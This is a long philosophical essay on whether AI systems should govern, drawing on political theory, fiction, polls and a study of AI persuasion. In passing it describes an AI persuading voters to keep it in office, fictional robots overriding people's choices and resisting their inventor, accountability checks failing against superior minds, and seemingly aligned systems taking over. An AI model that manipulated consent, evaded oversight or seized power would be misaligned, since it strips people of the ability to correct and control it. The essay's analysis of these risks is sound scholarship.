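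Two other defences of democracy may offer weaker grounds for rejecting rule by a machine, as Lechterman points out. People who value democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to a machine that reliably got better ones. Others value democracy as part of social equality, because giving some people more power than others suggests that they are wiser or worthier. But a machine would not live among the citizens or collect privileges from them, so giving it power might not insult anyone in that way.

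Brennan accepts that knowing better does not give anyone a right to rule, but he argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetence can take away a claim to power. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, the verdict wrongs him and nobody ought to enforce it. Brennan holds that people have a similar right against governments not to lose their liberty or property through important decisions that an incompetent body makes, or that a competent body makes carelessly or in bad faith. He thinks electorates often fail this test.

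The test would apply to each of a machine's decisions. If the machine set tariffs expertly but guessed about banks, it would have no claim to control the banks. Passing the test also doesn't entitle anyone to office. Many groups of 12 people might be competent to try the same man, but only the group the court has sworn in may convict him. Likewise, a machine, a well-advised council and an assembly of trained citizens might all be competent to ration water. Brennan would choose the system that performs best in practice, and premise 6 depends on this extra step.

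### When following works better than judging

Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role than Estlund did. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed the *normal justification thesis* about how to show that one person has authority over another. The normal way is to show that the second person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepted the first person's directives as binding and tried to follow them than if she tried to follow those reasons directly. These reasons include her duties as well as her wishes. The laundry's owner, for example, has a reason to leave enough water for the hospital, even if she has never thought about it.

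Accepting a directive as binding means letting it replace one's own judgment. Suppose the owner has to decide each morning whether she can run her washing machines without leaving others short. She is right on 60 days in 100, and the city's machine is right on 90. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 42 days, and the city's machine is right on 36 of those. She gets 90 days right if she always follows it, but only 60 if she overrules it whenever they disagree, the same as if she had never consulted it.

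Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A matchmaker might predict happy marriages better than couples do, but that would not give her authority over whom people marry.

The thesis also applies separately to each person and subject. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most people are. The city's machine could therefore have authority over some decisions and not others.

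| Decision | Would people comply better with their reasons by obeying the machine? | Is deciding for oneself more important? | Does the machine have authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much water each district may take | Yes | No | Yes |
| How a laundry reuses its rinse water | No, its owner knows more | No | No |
| Whether a couple should have a child during the drought | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Whether to save the orchard or the swimming pool | Unclear, since neither choice may be better | Perhaps | Not on this ground |

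A ruler usually claims power over everyone on a wide range of subjects, and the thesis will rarely support the whole claim. Raz thought existing governments also claim more authority than they have.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the thesis does not establish authority. If a woman would save more for her old age by obeying her thrifty brother, she has a good reason to take his advice. But that doesn't give him a right to her obedience, and she doesn't wrong him by spending the money. Estlund makes the same complaint, and it seems correct for private matters.

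The thesis is more convincing where people have to act together. Rationing works only if most households follow the same plan, so each household has a reason to follow the plan everyone else is following. But this favors whoever people already obey. If residents obey the council and ignore the machine, the council's plan may save more water even if the machine's is much better. On Raz's view, then, a machine could have authority over rationing only if it were good at rationing and people were ready to follow its orders.

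### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra's defence of a machine technocracy has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that the best policies by that standard should be enacted. The third is that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs. Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and says that people may treat his paper as void until it comes true.

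To set aside technical details, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". The box accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies achieve those goals far better than human experts' policies, but nobody can find out how it works. He asks whether the society should use it.

His premises don't quite lead to the conclusion that the box should have power. They concern which policies should go into effect and what is best at finding them, but a council could still examine the box's proposals each week and vote them through. If councillors kept rejecting good proposals, they would have a reason to reject fewer. To conclude that nobody should have to approve the proposals, Sætra would need another premise linking expertise to the right to impose a policy.

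Lechterman's list of a politician's duties shows where that premise matters. He allows that a chatbot might answer constituents' questions, draft bills and cast votes in a legislature. Software needs no right to rule to answer questions or draft bills, because neither binds anyone, but casting a vote helps make law and does require that right.

Sætra considers five objections to his conclusion.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
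|---|---|
| People need to take full part in politics to be satisfied. | Many take little part now, and a politics concerned with basic values might attract more of them. |
| People will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. | They would still set its goals, and some theories base legitimacy on results or a social contract. |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. | That would rule out even brake-assist systems in cars. What matters is who is responsible. |
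| Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, so people cannot fully control it. | People can judge it by its results, as politicians judge economists. |
| It becomes unclear who is accountable. | The producers or a human council can answer for it. |

The reply about brakes is weak because a driver chooses to buy the car and can take it back, and the brakes do not make rules for other people. A critic could object to computers that *govern* people's wellbeing without objecting to every computer that affects it. Several of the other replies amount only to the claim that a machine would be no worse than present governments. That is enough for Sætra, who says he would welcome a system that made government more efficient and changed nothing else, but not for someone who thinks present governments already fall short of what they owe people.

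He also requires that people set society's basic goals democratically, that a human body supervise the system, and that humans be able to step in when it fails. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when models trained on normal behaviour made errors. If the supervisors could cancel any policy, the machine would decide subject to a human veto, but if they could only replace it after a failure, it would rule, with goals set by people. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that government always contains some technocracy and advised against "trying to go all out".

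Even if an algorithm produces good results, questions remain about its right to rule. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, sets three standards for governing by algorithm: the ends must be justified, the procedures must be legitimate, and whoever governs must have the authority to do so. His "Algorithmic City" is the network of relations between people that search engines, social media and other software now shape. He argues that the power to shape these relations raises new difficulties for theories of authority and procedure, though he does not want to abolish it. In the drought city, for example, a family could break a law limiting each household to 80 litres to care for a sick child and then argue its case in court, but a valve that shuts at 80 litres would prevent the family from taking the extra water at all.

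Critics of machine rule want reasons for decisions, somebody to hold accountable, and authorisation from the people. Good results do not supply any of these, and a government can provide any one of them without the others.

### Reasons

Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand how they are made. Systems that govern by algorithm increasingly limit both, so relying on them threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a kettle might sit beside a novel. The workers know why this is efficient, but they could not find the kettle without the software. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this warehouse as it adopts more useful programs.

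Citizens would presumably know what each program was for, but he thinks that is not enough. People who face a tax audit should be able to examine and challenge the factors that led the software to choose them, even if they cannot follow every calculation.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) distinguishes opaque decisions from incomprehensible ones. A decision is *opaque* when people lack access to the reasoning behind it or the tools to interpret it. It is *incomprehensible* when no human mind could follow the reasoning even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let its score determine a sentence. COMPAS was opaque,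 but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood, so disclosing its method would have solved the problem.

Rost expects a superintelligent ruler to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. This may be true of some decisions, but finding an answer is often much harder than understanding it. Mathematicians, for example, can check many proofs that they could never have discovered. A machine might also govern better only because it reads every meter each minute and keeps a record of every complaint. In that case, it could explain each order in ordinary terms.

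In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov doubts that opacity is itself the problem, since it matters only when it violates duties that algorithms may not have. For example, a commissioner who refuses to explain why she cut off the northern districts violates a duty to their residents. If a machine has no such duty, it violates none by leaving the same decision unexplained.

One reply is that residents can make their claim against the city that installed the machine. A hospital that uses a diagnostic device still has a duty to explain a diagnosis, even though the device has no duties. And if the machine has no duties to the people it governs, that weakens the case for its right to rule. A flood owes people nothing, so they don't call it illegitimate, but they have no duty to obey it either.

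A machine that explained its orders would meet much of the demand for reasons, provided its explanations were good evidence. Language models can write a plausible case for almost anything. If the machine could argue equally well for closing the laundry and for keeping it open, the owner would learn little from either argument. She would do better with reasons she could check, such as the reservoir's level, the laundry's water use and the rule the machine had applied to every other business. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes for cases where nobody can explain an individual decision: published principles that stay stable, short letters in plain language for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered.

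Human governments meet the demand for reasons unevenly. Courts publish their reasoning, and Rost notes that a determined reader could in principle follow even a 200-page judgment. Cabinets often keep their discussions secret. Council members may approve a plan for incompatible reasons, and voters in a referendum give no reasons. So requiring reasons for every binding decision would rule out the secret ballot as well as government by machine. The demand is more convincing for decisions that single somebody out, such as an order to close one laundry, because the owner needs to know the grounds before she can challenge them.

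### Accountability

The owner may understand the order and still want somebody to answer for it. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: people can see what an institution does, a forum can make it justify itself, and somebody can impose consequences when it performs badly. One part can make up for a weakness in another. A central bank may reveal little about its discussions, but a legislature can still question its governor and later replace her.

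Rost mainly argues that these checks assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, a condition he calls *cognitive comparability*. Overseers need it to interpret a central bank's records, judge its testimony and recognise a failure. If a machine's abilities far exceeded theirs, all three checks could fail together. Suppose each check misses a serious abuse one time in five. If the checks fail independently, all three miss it only once in 125 times, but if they always fail together because the overseers don't understand the machine, all three miss it one time in five.

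He tests this on an imagined superintelligence that has a limited mandate, sincerely tries to carry it out, and must regularly have its powers renewed by people who can also override it. He finds that it fails four of six tests for structural reasons: legitimacy, accountability, correctability, and freedom from domination. Better institutions might meet the other two by keeping its scope limited and stopping one fault from bringing down the whole system. But political theory cannot yet explain how rulers could justify themselves to people who cannot follow their reasoning, or how people could contest a permanently superior mind. He thinks accountability and correctability depend more on technical progress, though he concedes that the checks tend to fail together partly for structural reasons.

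A defender of machine rule could object that Rost takes his tests from democratic theory and then finds that an undemocratic ruler fails them. Rost replies that courts, central banks and the European Union get mixed results on the same tests. That shows the tests can be used to distinguish between institutions, but it does not give someone who cares only about outcomes a reason to adopt them.

He may also underestimate what less intelligent people can check. Residents know whether water came out of their taps, and a council that cannot follow the reasoning behind the machine's forecasts can still compare them with what happened. Such checks work best for frequent decisions with visible results, and badly when the machine claims that the reservoir would have failed if the laundry had stayed open, since only the machine may be able to judge that. Rost adds that the machine could influence the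 figures people use to measure its success. The difficulty of checking is a problem for Raz's thesis too, since people need some way to tell that they do better by following the machine.

Explanation would make a machine easier to inspect and question, but it would still leave nobody to punish. How much that matters depends on what punishment is for. Punishment deters people from taking bribes, and a machine that doesn't want money needs no such deterrent. Officials can correct a bad ruler by removing him, and engineers could perhaps correct a machine by retraining it. But if the machine's error had killed the owner's husband, retraining it would not give her anyone who could admit fault. Sætra's proposal to hold the producers responsible would help, although they might reasonably object to being blamed for orders they could neither foresee nor prevent.

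Having a human review the machine's output may not help much either. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that the responsible clerks questioned fewer than 1% of the recommendations made by a Polish system for allocating employment resources. The recommendations may have been sound, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but a clerk who almost never disagrees is a poor safeguard if the system starts to go wrong. Reviewers who did understand the software would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts because, as Danaher notes, they would form a small elite that ordinary people would have to trust.

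Human governments are often slow to hold anyone accountable. The royal commission on Robodebt reported about four years after the scheme ended. Voters can remove a government, but they must judge hundreds of decisions with a single vote. Still, a commission can question ministers under oath and compare their accounts, and voters can punish a party years later. A machine that explained its decisions would improve on the records that officials keep, but someone would still have to testify about those decisions.

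### Authorisation

A usurper who explained every decree and paid compensation for every mistake would still have no right to rule. Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that good policies also need *authorisation*. If an assistant orders new office furniture without asking, the employer can feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture the next day. Slater thinks a society's important decisions must likewise come from the society itself, not merely match what it would have chosen.

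His test case is an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru studies public opinion and proposes policies that everyone agrees are better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy them. Then a politician ignores Landru's advice, and the outcome is bad. Angry citizens hold a referendum and vote to adopt Landru's policies automatically from then on. He assumes that these policies are good and reflect what people want.

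The referendum did authorise something, so Landru has a better claim than a usurper. Slater considers whether a vote every 50 years on keeping Landru would be enough. He sets no exact interval but argues that people must have a regular say, because a society governs itself over time, not through a single vote. In the drought city, someone who was 17 at the last vote would be 67 at the next, so the machine might have governed her whole adult life without her ever authorising it.

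He adds that people cannot authorise a policy they know nothing about. They can be responsible for a decision only if they understand something of its content and the reasons in its favour. So explanation is necessary for authorisation, but not sufficient. Not everyone has to understand the explanation directly, as long as some people can and they explain it to the rest. Danaher would see this as another way for an expert elite to gain power, but rival groups of explainers could at least correct one another.

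A similar difficulty affects a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, which Lechterman describes. Each citizen would train a personal bot on her political views, and the bots would negotiate laws with one another. She would have authorised her bot, but if the bots traded a garden ban for a lower sales tax overnight, she might wake up subject to a law she had never heard of. A vote on the finished bargain would meet Slater's conditions much better.

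People can also authorise each step towards a result they never authorised as a whole. Rost describes legislatures that see a machine succeed in one field and vote to put it in charge of another. If the city handed over one of its 20 departments every year, residents would approve 20 modest transfers and end up under machine rule without having voted on that outcome. A crisis could speed this up, since voters are likely to approve an unauthorised intervention afterwards if it worked.

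Good procedure cannot replace authorisation, as private companies show. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that such bodies can help to legitimise how a company moderates speech, but not its having that power at all. He likewise argues that aligning an AI system does not settle what gives it the right to govern. However, he uses "legitimacy" to mean that people *recognise* a power as rightful. People have recognised many tyrants, so widespread acceptance of a machine's rule would make it stable but would not prove that the machine had a right to rule.

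Human governments have a weaker claim to authorisation than they usually admit. No living person signed a contract to create the state. Some philosophers have answered that people consent by staying in the country. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, because he would have to jump into the sea to leave. Elections give governments a stronger claim, since they let people renew or withdraw a government's power every few years, but those who voted against the winner still have to obey.

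Elections also show that the right to rule does not depend on deciding better. Suppose the city elects a mayor who turns out to be less able than the man she defeated. She, not he, has the right to govern until the next election, even if everyone comes to agree that he would have done the job better. If residents voted to install a machine, its skill might be an excellent reason to vote for it, but its right to give orders would come from the vote.

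## What is lost if people are ruled well by something else?

Suppose the drought city votes its machine into office and the machine governs superbly. Nobody goes thirsty, every order comes with a reason that residents can check, and the laundries stay open. According to premise 7, people there have lost nothing important.

If residents are idle or lonely, the machine is not yet ruling well, and somebody should add work or company to its goals. Many complaints about machine rule can be answered this way, so they concern premise 3 rather than premise 7. Premise 7 is false only if people lose something that no ruler, however good, could give them.

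### Three societies that machines look after

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined people living alone in small underground rooms, where a global Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation by screen. Vashti, who lectures from her armchair, is content. Her son Kuno strengthens his muscles by walking up and down outside his room, then climbs to the surface without permission. He later warns her that the Machine is failing. Gasping sounds spoil the music and the bath water begins to smell. People complain, then get used to it. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, and only a few people on the surface are left to start again.

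This ending assumes that the Machine breaks down and that nobody has kept the ability to live without it. Each engineer knows only his own part of the Machine. The breakdown is plausible, because a machine with a one in 500 chance of stopping in any year has about an 18% chance of stopping within a century. But a good ruler could prepare people for a breakdown. The city's machine could make residents run the pumps by hand for a week every year, much as hospitals rehearse for power cuts.

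In Forster's "The Machine Stops", Kuno has another complaint, which would stand even if the Machine never failed. He tells his mother that he sees something like her on the screen, but he does not see her. Forster assumes that people who can have everything delivered will stop going out. That may be true of some people, but a ruling machine would not have to keep people apart.

In the American writer Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines never fail. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. Guarding comes before obeying, so they take over any task that could hurt somebody. They drug unhappy people or operate on their brains. A girl gives up the violin because the humanoids play better than she ever will. The humanoids' inventor, who had put the computer controlling them beyond human interference,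 tries to destroy it and fails. They operate on him too, and he wakes up contented. The girl's father tells them he is happy so that they will leave his brain alone.

Williamson assumes that a protector would count unhappiness as harm and would never let anyone accept a risk. A better set of orders could let adults climb mountains. But nobody forbade the violin. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and enormous numbers of people still play, so the girl might well have carried on for pleasure. A nurse would be harder to console, because she wants her patients to need what she does, and the humanoids have made her unnecessary.

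In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described a society whose machines are far more powerful than Williamson's and whose people are free and mostly content. The Culture, the setting of many of his novels, has thirty trillion citizens. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its starships and most of its artificial habitats, and no human has to work. Banks placed the status of humans on a starship somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

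Unlike the people in Williamson's town, Culture citizens can refuse anything, including medical treatment and long life. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result would affect has one vote. People can also leave. Before a great war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and those that voted against it broke away. Murderers are offered treatment, and a drone follows them for life to stop them from killing again. Williamson's humanoids all take their orders from one computer, whereas the Culture has many Minds, which can disagree.

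Whether this is machine rule depends on whether the votes bind the Minds. If they do, people govern and the Minds administer their decisions. But Banks adds that a starship's layout limits what its passengers can vote for, and that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to suggestions. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says simply that the Minds govern the worlds where people live. The essay doesn't explain how humans could make the Minds count the votes if the Minds decided to stop. People who leave lose the Culture's technology, and its agents keep supervising them.

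Banks also admitted that people "hate to feel useless". His solution is a small organisation called Contact, which does good works among less fortunate civilisations. Most citizens never join it, so they can feel useful only through what others do. The violinist in Williamson's story would be much happier in the Culture, but the nurse might still have no useful work.

### Growing up and staying a child

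In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill supposed, for the sake of argument, that a despot could see everything and govern a whole people well. He then asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He expected them to become passive. Few people, he argued, think a question through when their conclusion will have no effect, so people who never take part in public decisions stop thinking about public questions and gradually stop caring about anyone outside their own families. Mill admired the juries and assemblies of ancient Athens, and thought that English jurors learned, to a lesser degree, to weigh interests other than their own.

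To supply this good, the machine would have to let residents make real decisions, some of which they would get wrong, rather than organise debates and ignore the results. It would no longer be ruling on those matters, so a ruler can provide this good only by giving up some of its power.

Present democracies give most people little part in public decisions. If a million people voted at random between two options, one more voter would have about one chance in 1,250 of breaking a tie, and in most real elections the chance is far smaller. A juror can block a verdict alone where the court requires unanimity, but few people serve on juries often. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had seldom voted became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This gives some support to Mill's view that taking part in public decisions develops character, though it is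 a modest change in one habit. If a machine set a city's water tariffs but left each district's residents to decide how to share their water, more people might develop in this way than in a city where residents only elect a council.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, worried more about people losing the will to act than about their losing ability. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a new kind of despotism, mild and far-sighted. Its authority would resemble a parent's, except that it would try to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. Such a government would readily let people enjoy themselves, but it would try to be the only source of their happiness. It would rarely force anyone to act, but its small, complicated rules would constantly stop people from acting.

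Suppose the neighbours on one street used to meet to agree who could fill a bath on which day. Now each asks the machine and gets a fair answer within a second. The street wastes less water, but the neighbours have stopped talking to one another without anyone telling them to.

One could reply that having somebody else check their milk does not turn people into children, and that a neighbour who spends less time on baths has more time for a choir. Tocqueville did not say exactly where help turns into tutelage. A reasonable test seems to be whether the help makes people more capable, as it does pupils, or only more dependent on it. A machine that acted on his warning would sometimes have to refuse to help people who asked, and they would probably resent it.

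Tocqueville was describing what *democracies* might become. He imagined citizens who briefly left their dependence to choose their masters, then returned to it. Anyone who objects to machine rule on his grounds must therefore also think elections are not enough. He put his hopes in town government and voluntary associations, but many people in today's democracies take part in neither.

### The kind master

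Philip Pettit's objection is about freedom and does not depend on what machine rule would do to anyone's character. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considered a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes with her. She can do as she likes, but only while he continues to allow it. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A dominated person has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. Pettit holds that she is unfree, and that to be free she needs some way to stop the master from interfering, not a kinder master.

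Suppose a machine that nobody can remove wrongly cuts off five of a city's 50,000 households a year, while a council that voters can remove wrongly cuts off 500. On Pettit's account, people are less free under the machine, though far fewer of them suffer. The 500 households might reasonably question the value of their freedom. Pettit could answer that freedom is one good among several, but then the power to remove a ruler would have to be weighed against the ruler's kindness and would not always matter more.

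The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer objected that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will certainly never interfere, they see no loss of freedom, and if the slave has to flatter him to keep him kind, she has already lost the option of being rude. The disagreement is hard to settle with human masters because nobody can be certain what they will do, but a machine might be different. If its makers had built it so that it could not cut off a household without grounds, its good behaviour would be, in Wiener's terms, a constraint and not a preference, and it would have no power to interfere at will. But anyone able to alter the constraint would have that power.

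On Pettit's view, a right to dismiss the machine has to work in practice. If residents vote to remove it and nobody else can run the pumps, they will soon have no water. The loss of skills that Forster describes therefore matters even if the machine never breaks down, because people who cannot live without a ruler cannot credibly threaten to remove it. Much of the objection would not apply to voters who really could dismiss their machine.

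Of the goods these critics describe, this is the one present democracies come closest to giving everyone. Voters regularly remove governments, and governments know they can be removed, though no single voter can do it alone. Democracies still supply this good unevenly. A minority that loses every election depends on courts and protest, which is why Pettit wanted people to be able to contest decisions as well as vote.

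### Acting together

Hannah Arendt would have objected to the comparison between the machine and the council. In *The Human Condition*, she distinguished making from acting. A carpenter has a design before he starts, controls the wood and finishes when the table is done. People *act* when they begin something together and none of them controls the outcome. She thought philosophers since Plato had mistaken politics for a kind of making, because a maker can have a plan and give orders, while action is frustratingly unpredictable. Anyone who claims that a machine governs better than people repeats this mistake by treating good government as a product that either could supply.

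No ruler can provide some goods, and the clearest example is a promise that the people being ruled make to each other. If two districts argue about water for a month, they may end up with a plan, but also with new alliances, a few grudges and a promise about next summer. A machine could produce the same plan overnight, but it could not produce the promise, because only the districts can make it.

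An obvious objection is that people argue about water because they need to drink, and a good argument does not help a family whose tap is dry. Arendt could partly agree, because she thought many social questions were matters of administration. At a 1972 conference in Toronto, she said that nobody should need to debate whether people ought to have decent housing, but that whether it should be racially integrated was a political question. Her friend Mary McCarthy wondered what would be left for politics if it excluded so much. On Arendt's view, a machine could probably run the pumps. But when districts disagree about who should get less water, as these do, the administrative question contains a political one, and she gave no reliable way to separate them.

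She did not think existing democracies did much better. In *On Revolution* (1963), she complained that the American founders had given a place to act to citizens' representatives but not to the citizens themselves. Most people in a modern democracy will never act politically in her sense, except perhaps in a strike, a campaign or a residents' meeting. They could do some of those things under a ruling machine too, and organising against it would certainly count as political action.

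### Would people put up with it?

These objections concern what people ought to mind losing, but people might refuse to be ruled by machines whether or not the objections are sound. In *AI開始做政治決策，人類還能治理國家嗎？*, an extract in Chinese from their book *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie predict that many would refuse. Kissinger was a former American secretary of state, Schmidt had been a senior executive at Google, and Mundie had been one at Microsoft.

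Kissinger and colleagues grant that a machine's decisions may be rational, beneficial and open to explanation, and that people may even have accepted the idea of machine government. They think people might still prove ungovernable. A policy could protect the species for centuries and benefit people not yet born while hurting those alive now. A peace settlement could be rational but politically unacceptable to both sides. They think political communities rest on history, beauty, charm and shared feeling, and that a state run by reason alone might fall apart.

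This is a claim about stability, so it does not show that refusing would be wise. A machine that ruled well would also predict the revolt, as premise 1 requires, and count it against the settlement. It might then avoid the revolt by choosing a less efficient peace that let both armies march home with their flags. If it could not foresee that people would care about flags, it would not be making the better decisions that premise 1 assumes.

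Kissinger and colleagues also describe an opposing pressure to defer to the machine. The better its results, the less reason people would have to correct or ignore it, and a country competing with rivals might feel unable to stop using it. Leaders could come to depend on it for legitimacy. The book asks whether a machine would stop a loyal leader who tried to stay in office illegally.

Recent polls suggest that many Americans would at least dislike the arrangement. Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% rejected it and 15% were unsure. In the same poll, two-thirds turned down a blissful life like that of well-cared-for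 pet dogs, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions, according to the blogger Koenfucius (2026) in *Rule by AI*.

The comparison with dogs almost invites people to say no, although the pollsters did not invent it. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* attributes a similar image, of people as pet labradors, to Elon Musk. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, accused Blue Rose of leading with an alarming answer about superintelligence in an earlier survey on AI and burying the finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. But other pollsters have found much the same reluctance. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control.

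These answers come from people who have never been ruled by a machine. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experiences she likes, and expected most people to refuse to plug in. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already plugged in and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. People may be attached to whatever life they already have, as Vashti is to life in her room in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". A generation that grew up under a good machine might therefore refuse to go back to elections as firmly as Americans today refuse to be a machine's pets.

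### Consent to a ruler who argues better

Instead of choosing a worse policy, a machine that foresaw a refusal could persuade people to agree. Their agreement could then be weak evidence that they wanted its rule, depending on how it had persuaded them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets. In the main design, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change that followed a non-political chat. To give the humans a good chance, the researchers let the debaters, four of them world champions, choose the topics, gave them about eight hours of paid preparation,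 and paid them more the more persuasive they were. Most of the debaters later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, then took part again.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
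| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

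Consent normally still counts when someone has been persuaded to give it, as when a surgeon talks a frightened patient into an operation. The patient's agreement counts partly because bad arguments would have been less likely to persuade her. In these experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so a change of mind was poor evidence that the person had been given a good reason.

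Suppose 60% of the drought city opposes keeping the machine. In the experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If those rates held for the whole city and no supporters changed sides, the machine could raise its support from 40% to about 69%. Human campaigners would raise it to 54% to 60%, which would also win the vote. The greater danger in this example is that only one side is campaigning, whereas in an ordinary election rival campaigns can cancel out much of each other's effect.

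The figures probably exaggerate what the machine could do. The participants were paid volunteers who spent 14 minutes with a stranger, and they had less at stake than people choosing a ruler. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. But the effect only has to last until the vote, and a machine that already answers residents' questions about their water could talk to them every day.

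The experiments suggest some rules for a vote on keeping such a machine. It could stay silent about its own future for the six months before the vote, so that most of the effect of earlier conversations might fade. It could answer questions only at human length and speed, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. Or its opponents could have an equally capable AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could still tilt the contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Residents would need to have these limits built in before the machine took office.

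## Would aligned machines be safer rulers than people?

Someone can accept that people would lose something under a ruling machine and still argue that it would be safer than the people who would otherwise hold power. This comparative argument doesn't require the machine to decide as well as the best human rulers, as the argument for machine rule does. Recent defenders of the comparative argument add that human rulers may soon be more dangerous than any in the past, because they will command machines that never refuse an order.

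### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2006 essay he defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any challenge to its supremacy. A world democracy, a global dictatorship or a ruling machine could each be a singleton.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted AI systems by what people would ask of them. An *oracle* answers questions, such as how many weeks of water a city has left in a drought. A *genie* carries out a command, such as repairing the city's leaking mains, and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad aims, perhaps for centuries. A genie told to keep the city supplied with water forever is nearly a sovereign, because the command leaves so many decisions to it.

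An oracle would be easier to confine than a sovereign, but the oracle would help whoever controlled it, including a criminal. A sovereign would be hard to hijack once running, but its makers would have to get its aims right the first time. The argument that aligned machines would be safer rulers than people relies on that resistance to hijacking.

*Handover* is the deliberate transfer of governing power to aligned AI systems to serve human interests. An aligned system is one that reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. *Successionism* is the view that AI systems should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. In an AI *takeover*, the systems seize power without anyone's agreement. Someone can favour handover while opposing both successionism and takeover. But if people handed power to a system that only seemed aligned, they would bring about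 the same result as a takeover.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis as an example of successionism. The essay calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one. Teslo thinks few people hold that view. She found handover much more popular in San Francisco, where she had lived for only three weeks, and reports that many people there regard a benevolent AI ruler as one of the better outcomes.

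### A president with obedient machines

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, defended handover in October 2026. His argument has four premises:

- *Service.* The state is a service provider. It supplies order, coordination and redistribution so that people can pursue their own aims, and they should automate it if machines do this better, just as they would automate refuse collection.
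- *Refusal.* Would-be tyrants fail in today's democracies because they need soldiers and workers, who can refuse.
- *Replacement.* AI will probably replace both.
- *Seizure.* Whoever commands the AI could then take power and keep it for good, unless the AI itself is loyal to democracy.

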